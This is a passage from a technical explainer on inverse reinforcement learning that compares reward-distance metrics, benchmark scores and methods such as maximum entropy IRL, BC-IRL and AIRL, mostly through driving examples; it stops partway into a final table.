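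EPIC also bounds the regret from optimising the wrong reward, whatever the dynamics. The regret is at most the EPIC distance multiplied by the size of the true reward and by 16K/(1 − γ), where K depends on how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions made by the optimal policies for the two rewards. With 32 states, 4 actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.95, K can reach 4,096, which makes the multiplier 16K/(1 − γ) about 1.3 million, so in practice EPIC is more useful for ranking rewards than for certifying one.

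*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Its alternative, DARD, takes the dynamics into account. So do the STARC distances (Standardised Reward Comparison) of Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*. One version starts by picking any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and computing its value function V under each reward. It then replaces each reward with

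E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ follows the dynamics. This removes both shaping and any shifting of reward between possible next states. The remaining steps are to divide each result by its length and measure how far apart they are. Halving that figure gives a scale from 0 to 1.

We can try this on the truck example with the random policy. In the "polite truck" columns, the truck moves over when a car comes up behind it.

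| State and action | True, original road | Shaped, original road | True, polite truck | Shaped, polite truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind truck, keep | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| Behind truck, change | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Clear road, keep | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Clear road, change | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The distance is 0 on the original road and 0.89 with the polite truck. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that values near 0 mean almost the same ranking of policies and values near 1 mean almost the opposite ranking. It places unrelated rewards near 0.5, although this formula gives 0.71 for two perpendicular vectors. With uniform sampling, EPIC also gives 0 over the transitions possible on the original road and 0.89 over all combinations of state, action and next state. To test how well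 a reward transfers, an engineer should therefore use the new road's dynamics, or at least include its transitions.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives neither bound on this regret. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, they found that the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. In larger problems, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be poor. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order.

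A STARC distance may also be too strict, because it depends on the whole ranking of policies. A reward that ranks the right policy first can still score badly if it misranks policies that a well-trained car would never use.

### Agreement about pairs of trajectories

People who can't write down their reward can often say which of two drives was better, so one way to test a learned reward is to measure the share of pairs it ranks the same way they do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) calls this measure accuracy and describes it as the main way of evaluating the reward models used to train language models.

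A learned reward can have high accuracy and still produce a terrible policy. Suppose a car has ten ways to pass a truck, with true returns of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. The learned reward gives nine of them their true returns but assigns 11 to the worst, which is cutting in just in front of the truck. It ranks 36 of the 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 80 per cent, but the car trained on it cuts in and gets a true return of 1 instead of 10. With a hundred options and one such mistake, accuracy would be 98 per cent. Low accuracy is also compatible with a good policy. If a reward put the best option first and the other nine in reverse order, the car would choose the best option even though the reward's accuracy was only 20 per cent.

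Accuracy also depends on which pairs are chosen. If no human driver in the recordings ever cuts in, pairs taken from the recordings would give the first reward an accuracy of 100 per cent.

Experiments with language models suggest the same. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a general benchmark was negatively correlated with how much the policy improved, while accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted improvement much better. For driving, this suggests that the pairs should come from drives the trained policy might produce on the new road.

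### When the experts are human drivers

Nobody knows a human driver's true reward, so driving researchers can't measure suboptimality or the distance to the true reward. Instead, they mostly use open-loop tests, which compare the planned trajectory with the one the human drove, and closed-loop tests, in which the planner drives in a simulator.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark, which has both open-loop and closed-loop scores. It contains 1,282 hours of human driving from four cities. The open-loop score depends on errors in position and heading. The closed-loop score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2), multiplied by penalties that can reduce it to zero, for instance after an at-fault collision. A car that makes half the expected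 progress but is otherwise perfect would score 13.5/16, or 84 per cent.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a negative correlation between the two kinds of score. None of the planners below uses a reward learned by IRL, so the results are evidence about the measures rather than about IRL. Scores are out of 100.

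| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, traffic replays the recording | Closed-loop, traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

IDM is a simple rule for following the car in front. It may drive safely in a different lane from the human, which lowers only its open-loop score. PDM-Open is a small neural network that predicts the human's path from the lane's centre line and the car's motion, ignoring other traffic. It predicts well, but when it drives, its errors build up and can take it off the road. PDM-Closed simulates 15 variants of IDM's plan and picks the best.

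The most revealing case is PDM-Hybrid, which adds learned corrections only to the part of PDM-Closed's plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller doesn't use that part, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84.

Karnchanachari and colleagues found a similar reversal. Their learned planner, UrbanDriver, scored 0.90 in open loop and 0.67 to 0.68 in closed loop, while IDM scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.73 to 0.76 in closed loop. To test generalisation, they also trained UrbanDriver only on Las Vegas data. Its closed-loop score with reactive traffic was 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Training in one city and testing in others would also suit a test of learned rewards.

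Closed-loop scores are clearly the better guide to driving, but they have two problems. First, the benchmark's designers chose the weights, so the score is a hand-written reward, and a planner can do well by optimising something close to it, as PDM-Closed does. Second, the simulated traffic is unrealistic. Replayed cars ignore the planner's car, while reactive ones follow IDM, which may favour planners built on the same rule. The human's own drive scores 12 points less than PDM-Closed in reactive traffic, presumably in part because the other cars no longer move as they did when the human was responding to them.

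A learned reward can be partly checked without knowing the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, reasoning that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. However, methods with the same bias could all learn the same wrong reward. A more direct test would be to record the same drivers in changed conditions, such as towing a caravan, and keep those recordings out of training. The learned reward would then be used to train a policy for those conditions. If this policy predicted what the drivers do better than both behaviour cloning and the same method without the disambiguating step, that would be good evidence that disambiguation helped.

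## Picking one reward by a fixed rule

The easiest way to resolve ambiguity is to add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, without collecting new data. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) sorts IRL methods by their rule. Most early methods look for the reward that best separates the expert's behaviour from the alternatives, while most later ones maximise entropy. Such a rule picks one reward but adds no information about the driver, so that reward may still be wrong on a new road.

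### The largest margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell chose the reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as much as possible. The Gradient sets out their method for a small problem with known dynamics, a driver who always acts optimally and a reward that depends on the state alone. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Let P* be the transition probabilities under the driver's own actions, and Pₐ those under some other action a. The driver's policy is optimal exactly when

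(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a.

The term (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the driver's policy. The inequality therefore requires the driver's action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that action a leads to.

Of the many rewards that meet this condition, Ng and Russell's linear programme picks the one that maximises

Σ [Q(s, driver's action) − Q(s, next best action)] − β Σ |R(s)|,

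where both sums run over states and every reward must stay within fixed limits. Without limits, doubling the reward would always double the first sum, which is the margin. The second sum favours rewards that are zero in most states, and the engineer chooses its weight β.

In the two-state truck scene, with γ = 0.5 and rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the margin is the clear road's reward minus the truck's. If β is below 1, the programme gives the clear road 1 and the truck −1. This is twice the true reward minus a constant, so it is harmless. If β is above 1, the programme gives both states zero.

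The rule does less well if the engineer allows a separate reward for each action. The reward for changing lane behind the truck then cancels out of the margin, but it matters if the truck starts moving over for cars behind it. With the other three rewards at the limits that maximise the margin, a positive value for this reward makes the car weave behind the truck for ever, and a negative one makes it keep its lane correctly. If β is between 0 and 1, the penalty sets this reward to zero and the two behaviours tie. If β is between 1 and 2, the programme rewards only keeping lane on the clear road, and the car behaves correctly. The engineer can't tell from the recordings which β to use.

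For larger problems, the reward can be a weighted sum of features. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the programme that limits each weight to between −1 and 1. Suppose the features are the speed, distance and left-lane rewards from the motorway scene. Each adds 1 to the margin there, so the programme gives all three a weight of 1. When the left lane is queuing, staying scores 2.6 more on speed and changing scores 1 more on each of the other two, so the car stays. That suits a driver who cares about speed but not one who likes the left lane. If the engineer had instead limited the sum of the weights, any split among the three would have given the same margin.

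Real drivers are seldom optimal under any simple reward. Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method that Osa and colleagues describe, tolerates some mistakes. It looks for weights w under which the demonstrated route scores better than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. Training minimises ½‖w‖² plus the average amount by which the demonstrations fall short of this margin. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which they say often happens when the expert is imperfect.

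### Matching the driver's features

Abbeel and Ng wanted a policy that does as well as the expert, and their method produces a reward only along the way. With the reward written as w·φ, where φ is the list of known features, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most one, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
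3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for w·φ, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the algorithm finishes, a person can choose one of the policies. Alternatively, the algorithm can mix them so that their average feature totals match the expert's. The car then uses one policy, selected at random, for each drive.

Abbeel and Ng prove that this works with enough recordings. With 15 features, γ = 0.9 and a maximum possible return of 10, their proof requires about 19,000 recordings to guarantee coming within 1 of the expert's return with 95 per cent probability. In their driving simulator, however, they used one two-minute recording for each of five driving styles, ran 30 rounds and chose a policy by inspection. Each policy visibly reproduced its style, including one that involved hitting as many cars as possible.

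The weights are much less reliable than the policies. One demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, so the recording contains no time in the other lanes or off the road. The learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane, and −0.01 and −0.02 for driving off the road on the left and right. If the middle lane were closed, a new policy trained on these weights would drive off the road rather than use either remaining lane, leaving aside the features for nearby cars. Abbeel and Ng guarantee nothing about the weights.

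Matching features doesn't determine the policy either. Suppose a driver always keeps a gap of 30 metres. A car that keeps either 10 or 50 metres, chosen at random with equal probability before each trip, has the same average gap. If the reward is proportional to the gap, the two are equally good, but if being very close is especially bad, the car is worse than the driver. Ziebart and colleagues point out that many mixtures of policies can match the same feature totals and that Abbeel and Ng give no way to choose among them.

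### The most random distribution that fits

Maximum entropy IRL makes that choice. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the driver's average feature totals, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because it shows no preference beyond what the match requires. If P(ζ) is the probability of trajectory ζ, f(ζ) its feature totals and f̃ the driver's average, the problem is to maximise

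−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

To solve it, attach a multiplier w to the feature constraint and set the derivative for each P(ζ) to zero. This makes log P(ζ) equal to w·f(ζ) plus a constant, so

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to one. The multipliers act as the reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

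Finding w is the same as maximising the likelihood of the recordings. The gradient is the driver's average feature totals minus the model's. If the driver uses motorways more than the model predicts, training raises the weight on motorways until the two match. There are too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forwards to get the expected use of each road.

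The entropy here is measured over whole trajectories, not single choices. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational model, which compares actions one at a time, gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. For new trips with a known start and destination, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's, compared with 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. The road network was the same as in training, so this is evidence that the model predicts routes well, but not that it found the right reward.

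The formula for P(ζ) assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies the formula by the probability of the outcomes, which makes the model predict risky actions too often. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 and another gives 2 or −2 with equal chance. Both are worth 0 on average, but the gamble's weight is (e² + e⁻²)/2, about 3.8, against 1 for the safe action, so the model predicts the gamble 79 per cent of the time. If a real driver chose each half the time, the learned reward would wrongly imply that the driver dislikes the gamble. Osa and colleagues call this one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart published in 2010, fixes it by letting each action depend only on what has happened so far. In this example it predicts each action half the time.

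### Whether maximum entropy removed the ambiguity

Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, write that the maximum entropy principle "eliminated the reward ambiguity". *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly says the method yields a unique reward parameter, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as a way to resolve the ambiguity of IRL.

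Ziebart and colleagues claimed only that entropy resolves "the ambiguity in choosing a distribution over decisions", and in the same paper they call recovering the exact reward weights an ill-posed problem. Textbooks can blur the difference between these two problems. Gammelli and colleagues, for example, introduce the method as finding a distribution over reward functions, but their formula is for a distribution over trajectories.

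Only one distribution over trajectories has the highest entropy, but many reward weights can produce it. Suppose the left lane is the faster lane in every recorded scene. Feature 1 records whether the car is in the left lane, and feature 2 records whether it is in the faster lane. Overtaking has features (1, 1) and staying has (0, 0), so the probability of overtaking depends only on the sum of the two weights. If the driver overtakes 73 times in 100, the weights must add up to 1, and any pair that does so fits perfectly.

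Now the car reaches a scene where the left lane is slower. Option A is the left lane, with features (1, 0), and option B is the right lane, with features (0, 1).

| Weights | Probability of overtaking in the recorded scene | Probability of A in the new scene |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| (10, −9) | 0.73 | 1.00 |

All four rows give the same distribution in the recorded scene and therefore the same entropy, so the principle can't be used to choose between them. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) describe a practical version of this problem in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*. Learned rewards can absorb accidental correlations in the demonstrations, and policies trained on those rewards often do badly when the dynamics change.

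In practice, the learned weights depend on their starting values and on any penalty added in training. Plain gradient ascent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because the two features are always equal. If it starts from (0, 0) it ends at (0.5, 0.5), but if it starts from (0.8, −0.2) it ends at (1, 0). A small penalty on the squared weights would also lead to (0.5, 0.5). An engineer who trains a neural network from random starting values may therefore get a different reward each time, even though each one fits the demonstrations equally well.

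The tie holds only if the features are equal in every option the driver had, including the rejected ones. If the driver could also have moved into a slow left lane and never did, the weights (1, 0) would fit badly, because they make that option as likely as overtaking. The claim of a unique parameter is therefore true when no weighted combination of the features has the same total on every available trajectory, which the engineer can check before training.

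Even when the weights are unique, they are unique only for the chosen list of features. If the list had left out the left lane, all the weight would have gone to speed, and the engineer would have seen no ambiguity. At the other extreme, with a separate feature for every state and action, the reward again has the one free value per state that Cao and colleagues derived.

Another rule chooses the most central reward among those that fit. Baheri (2023), in *Understanding Reward Ambiguity Through Optimal Transport Theory in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defines this as the reward with the smallest total distance to the others. The paper has no experiments. Its theorem that the inferred reward converges to the true one as recordings accumulate looks wrong as a general result. The proof infers that two rewards are the same because their expected values match, but the weights in the table above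 give matching expected values for different rewards.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

Szot and colleagues attribute the overfitting of maximum entropy rewards to the objective, which raises the reward along the expert's trajectories relative to everything else. This reward is enough to reproduce the expert, but it may not guide a policy that starts elsewhere.

Their alternative, BC-IRL, alternates between two levels. At the inner level, the policy takes a training step on the current reward, using a common reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. At the outer level, the algorithm measures the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states, then adjusts the reward to reduce it. If the reward's parameters are ψ and the updated policy's are θ′, the adjustment uses the chain rule,

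∂L/∂ψ = (∂L/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂ψ),

where L is the squared difference. The second factor shows how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy's training step. Unlike ordinary behaviour cloning, BC-IRL uses the expert's actions to train only the reward. The policy learns by exploring, so it also collects rewards in states that the expert never visited.

In the first test, a point moved on a plane towards a goal in the centre, and the four demonstrations together formed an X. AIRL, the adversarial method based on maximum entropy, learned an X-shaped reward, whereas BC-IRL learned a reward that rises towards the goal from every side. The researchers then trained new policies from starting points between the arms of the X. The average final distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward, 0.53 with AIRL's and 0.36 with exact maximum entropy IRL. With only three training runs per method,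 the standard errors on the last two figures were larger than the figures. When an obstacle blocked the way, BC-IRL scored 0.79 and exact maximum entropy IRL 0.83, a difference too small to show which is better.

The stronger evidence comes from a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides. With targets from the same cube, new policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 100 per cent of the time, and those trained on AIRL's succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The researchers then enlarged the cube, and in a second set of tests they also excluded the starts and targets used in training. The table gives success rates in per cent.

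| Test | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | BC-IRL's old policy | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm cube | 100 | 96 | 94 | 86 |
| 40 cm cube | 100 | 94 | 70 | 56 |
| 55 cm cube | 76 | 34 | 48 | 35 |
| 25 cm, unseen positions only | 100 | 98 | 87 | 73 |
| 40 cm, unseen positions only | 100 | 88 | 70 | 52 |
| 55 cm, unseen positions only | 78 | 34 | 49 | 39 |

The training cube fills only about 5 per cent of the largest test cube. There, policies trained on AIRL's reward did no better than copying the expert, while those trained on BC-IRL's still succeeded about three times in four. (The paper's appendix gives AIRL 38 per cent instead of 34 in the first 55-centimetre test, which hardly changes the comparison.) Increasing the number of demonstrations from five to 100, all from the same small cube, made little difference. With five, success in the 55-centimetre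 test was 69 per cent for BC-IRL and 42 per cent for AIRL. In a third task, with a three-fingered robot and a single demonstration, BC-IRL finished about half as far from the target as AIRL.

These results show that the choice of rule affects generalisation, but not that AIRL's reward had the wrong best policy. When Szot and colleagues gave AIRL's reward three times as much training in the point task without an obstacle, the distance from the goal fell to 0.08. The X-shaped reward peaked near the goal, so its main fault was giving too little guidance on the way there. A hand-written reward for reaching the goal, which is correct by definition, failed in the obstacle task for the same reason. A hand-written reward for each bit of progress beat BC-IRL's. BC-IRL takes only one policy step for each change to the reward, so it presumably favours rewards that quickly steer a policy in the right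 direction.

The later paper *EvIL* (2024) supports this reading and attributes the difficulty to potential shaping. Standard IRL objectives do not distinguish between rewards that differ only by such shaping, so they can return a reward that ranks policies correctly but is hard to train on. The paper's method, which uses evolution strategies, needed less experience than earlier methods to retrain policies, both in the original environment and in unseen ones.

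*TW-CRL* (2025) found that other methods also do worse away from the demonstrated goals. In its maze, all the demonstrations had the goal in the same cell. When the goal could be in any cell, the average return fell from 159 to 55 for GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, but only from 253 to 221 for TW-CRL's own reward-learning method. The comparison didn't include BC-IRL. It is also a weaker test of a finished reward than the robot-arm experiment, because the learners also trained with the wider range of goals.

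In the left-lane problem, BC-IRL can't distinguish the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) either, because they give every action in the recorded scenes the same reward and so produce the same policy updates and the same copying error. Since the driver's left lane was always the faster one, the engineer needs either an assumption that excludes one of the features or recordings from a road where the left lane isn't always faster.

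## Limiting what the reward may depend on

An engineer can also restrict the form of the reward before looking at the recordings. The most common restriction is to state-only rewards, which depend on where the car is and not on what it does there. Unlike the choice of a margin or an entropy, this restriction is an assumption about the driver. It can be enough to identify the driver's reward if that reward does depend only on state, but otherwise it excludes the true reward from the candidates.

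The true reward in the two-state truck scene depends only on the state, and is 1 on the clear road and 0 behind the truck. The misleading shaped reward also depends on the action, so the restriction excludes it. In the recordings, an entropy-regularised driver with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 changes lane behind the truck 62 per cent of the time and keeps lane on the clear road 62 per cent of the time. Both actions earn the same immediate reward in each state, so the driver's preference must come from the states they lead to. Since log(0.62/0.38) is about 0.5, the clear road's value must be 0.5/0.5 = 1 higher than the truck's. With these values, Cao and colleagues' formula correctly gives a reward that is 1 higher on the clear road.

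With 20 states and 5 actions, each state gives four such comparisons, so there are 80 equations for the 20 free values. These equations determine the reward up to a constant unless some non-constant potential has the same expected value at the next step whichever action the driver takes.

For example, a delivery van goes from its depot to customer A or customer B and then has to return. The true reward is 1 at A and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. A reward of 4 at the depot, −1 at A and −2 at B also depends only on the state and produces the same behaviour. But if the next van is allowed to wait at the depot, this second reward makes it wait there for ever and earn none of the true reward.

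### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) applies the restriction to problems that are too large for solving these equations directly. It trains a policy and a classifier in turn, and the classifier learns to tell the policy's steps from the expert's. The classifier's probability that a step came from the expert is

D = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s)),

where π is the current policy and f is a learned function. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), or f plus an entropy bonus. Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier can only guess, so D = 1/2 and f = log π(a|s).

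If f can be any function of state and action, this is the same suspect reward as before, which makes a new car repeat the old policy everywhere. Fu and colleagues therefore built f from two learned functions,

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

After training, the engineer keeps g as the reward and discards h. To see why this works, suppose that each action has only one possible outcome and that the true reward is r(s). With λ = 1, log π(a|s) equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

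[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)].

The left side depends only on the current state, so V − h must be the same at every state the car could reach next. If the sets of next states for different current states overlap enough, V − h is the same everywhere, and g equals r plus a constant. The term h then contains the value function, which would otherwise have ended up in the reward as shaping.

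Fu and colleagues call the overlap requirement decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and all states must be linked directly or through a chain. In the truck scene, each state can lead to itself or the other, so the condition holds. For the van, the depot links A with B, but nothing links the depot with the customers. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay where it is can satisfy the condition. For the van, the recordings would then have to come from drivers who could have waited at the depot.

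*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists four requirements for the guarantee: state-only rewards, deterministic dynamics, enough links among the states, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Random outcomes are a problem because f then depends on which next state occurs, while log π(a|s) does not. Linked states are also not enough when outcomes are random. In a three-state example from *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the middle state leads to each of the three with probability 1/3, and the car never leaves the other two. All three are linked, but chance picks the next state, so the driver's choices contain no information about which state is better.

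The paper proposes a different condition, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and |S| is the number of states. This holds whenever the policy ends up moving among the same set of states wherever it starts. A follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), proves that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy the condition, and concludes that AIRL is not the cause of poor transfer.

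However, the condition looks insufficient, because the delivery van satisfies it and the van's reward is still ambiguous. The proof averages over the expert's actions, which discards the comparisons between actions that identify the reward. The random matrices also don't resemble driving, where a car can reach only a few nearby states in the next second.

### The altered maze and the disabled ant

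Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, in which only one state gave a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward. After the dynamics changed, a policy trained on this recovered reward was optimal, whereas one trained on a reward that could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

They then tried two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point had to get round a wall to a goal, and the opening moved from the left side to the right after the reward had been learned. In the second, a four-legged "ant" robot learned to run, then had to move forwards with its two front legs shrunken and disabled. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) repeated both tests. In the altered maze, new policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored −8.1,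 compared with −19.3 for those trained on its state-action reward and −5.0 for those trained on the true reward, where higher is better.

The disabled ant was harder. In Fu and colleagues' test, the state-only reward led to a score of 130, far above the −59 of a policy copied from the healthy ant but well below the 316 for the true reward. Qureshi and colleagues got 176, compared with 433 for the true reward. In both tests, the learned reward led to about 41 per cent of the true reward's score.

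Gleave and colleagues did not reproduce the maze result. In their maze, AIRL's state-only reward transferred badly. The reward was restricted in the same way, so something else about the training must matter.

### The part played by the training algorithm

Fu and colleagues had already noticed that the reward can lose the guidance it gave to earlier, less capable policies, because during training it only has to correct the current policy. A policy trained from scratch then has little to learn from. To reduce this effect, they trained the classifier on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

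*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared two policy optimisers: PPO, which learns only from data collected by the current policy, and SAC, which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus. The tests covered three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, one of which doubled the length of its legs. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best in all five tests, and performed almost as well as training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, even though SAC was better at imitating the expert in the original environment.

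The reason is less clear. According to the paper, SAC's entropy bonus leaves an extra term in the reward that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. But the derivation assumes an expert without this bonus, whereas Fu and colleagues' theory assumes an expert with it. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the problem to noisier updates from reusing old data. Their calculation reweights that data to match the current policy, which standard SAC doesn't do. The two papers share two authors and report the same five transfers, so the practical advice has better support than either explanation.

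A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the state-only assumption was wrong. Relearning the reward with a different optimiser is worth trying before giving up the assumption.

### Rewards that hold across groups of drivers

A state-only reward can still depend on the wrong features, for example by favouring the left lane when the driver only cares about speed. Ovinnikov and colleagues try to remove such accidental correlations by dividing the demonstrations into groups, for instance by driver, and requiring the reward to explain every group.

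Ordinary maximum entropy IRL matches the average feature totals across all recordings. Ovinnikov and colleagues add a penalty for each group, equal to the squared difference between that group's average feature totals and the model's. A neural network computes the features, so training can change them to reduce the penalty. Suppose commuters spend 90 per cent of their time in the left lane and visitors 50 per cent, but both avoid slow trucks equally. No single model can match both lane figures, so training with the penalty shifts the features away from lane position and towards avoiding trucks. For large problems, the method adds a similar penalty to the loss of AIRL's classifier. This penalty is the squared slope of each group's loss with respect to the scale of the classifier's output, and it is zero when no small rescaling would fit that group better.

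The first test was a small grid in which three groups of very different sizes took different routes to the same goal. Standard maximum entropy IRL overfitted to the recorded routes. The penalised reward reflected all three routes, which should help if an obstacle later blocks one of them. The two methods were compared only visually.

The second test used five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations for each. After learning a reward, the researchers randomly changed the robot's body mass and trained a policy from scratch. The table shows the true return with AIRL, averaged over five training runs. The smoothness penalty is a standard alternative that stops the reward from changing too sharply and does not use groups.

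| Robot | Expert | AIRL alone | With smoothness penalty | With group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The group penalty improved on plain AIRL for every robot, but for the walker, hopper and half-cheetah the smoothness penalty gave most or all of that gain. The humanoid was the only robot for which the group penalty's lead over the smoothness penalty was larger than the spread between training runs. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making the reward easier to learn from, not from removing accidental correlations. Learning all the rewards with SAC may also have made plain AIRL perform worse than it could have.

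The method did no better than its rivals in the original environment, as one would expect if it resolves ambiguity. But the researchers chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot and reported the best settings, and they say the right strength depends heavily on the data and the environment. An engineer learning a reward from human drivers can't choose the strength this way, because the true return is unknown.

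The groups were also artificial. The researchers made the demonstrations diverse by taking one expert policy per robot and adding random noise to some of its actions. Real drivers differ systematically and also share habits. If the left lane is faster for every group, the penalty can't separate a reward for speed from a reward for driving in the left lane. The penalty can also remove a real preference that is stronger in some drivers than in others, because such a preference looks like an accidental correlation.

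Ovinnikov and colleagues also point out a conflict with state-only rewards. If the model receives only states, the learned reward can still reflect differences in how groups act, because those differences can lead the groups to different states.

### Few switches and few features

Another restriction limits how complicated the reward can be. An engineer may use masks derived from language to hide features that a person's instructions imply are irrelevant, or may prefer the simplest reward that fits the demonstrations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) develops two versions of the second approach for tasks with a fixed end, in which the reward may change along the way. For example, a driver might hurry for an hour and then start looking for petrol.

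A reward that can change at every step makes the ambiguity much worse, because each step has its own free value for every state. The first version therefore looks for a reward that changes as few times as possible. The algorithm starts at the end of the task and finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain, then does the same for the steps before it. Shehab and colleagues prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. The resulting reward isn't always unique, because the algorithm accepts any constant reward that fits a stretch. If a stretch lasts only one step, one value per state remains free.

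The second version assumes that the reward is always a mixture of the same few features, with weights that vary over time. A matrix whose columns are the rewards for successive steps therefore has low rank. Finding the lowest rank is computationally hard, so the method uses a standard approximation and minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values. The engineer doesn't have to know the features in advance.

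The experiments used a grid of 25 cells and tasks of 50 steps. Given the expert's exact policy, the first method found all five switches in the reward. Given only recordings of the expert, it needed 8 million to find all five. It found an average of 3.5 with 1 million recordings and 1.1 with 200,000. When the data are uncertain, a reward with fewer switches fits within the margin of error, so the method misses some of the real ones.

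To test transfer, Shehab and colleagues learned a low-rank reward from the exact policy and trained new policies in two altered grids, one with walls and one with cells where the agent tended to get stuck. They measured how well each policy predicted an agent trained on the true reward. The table gives log-likelihoods, where values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
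|---|---|---|
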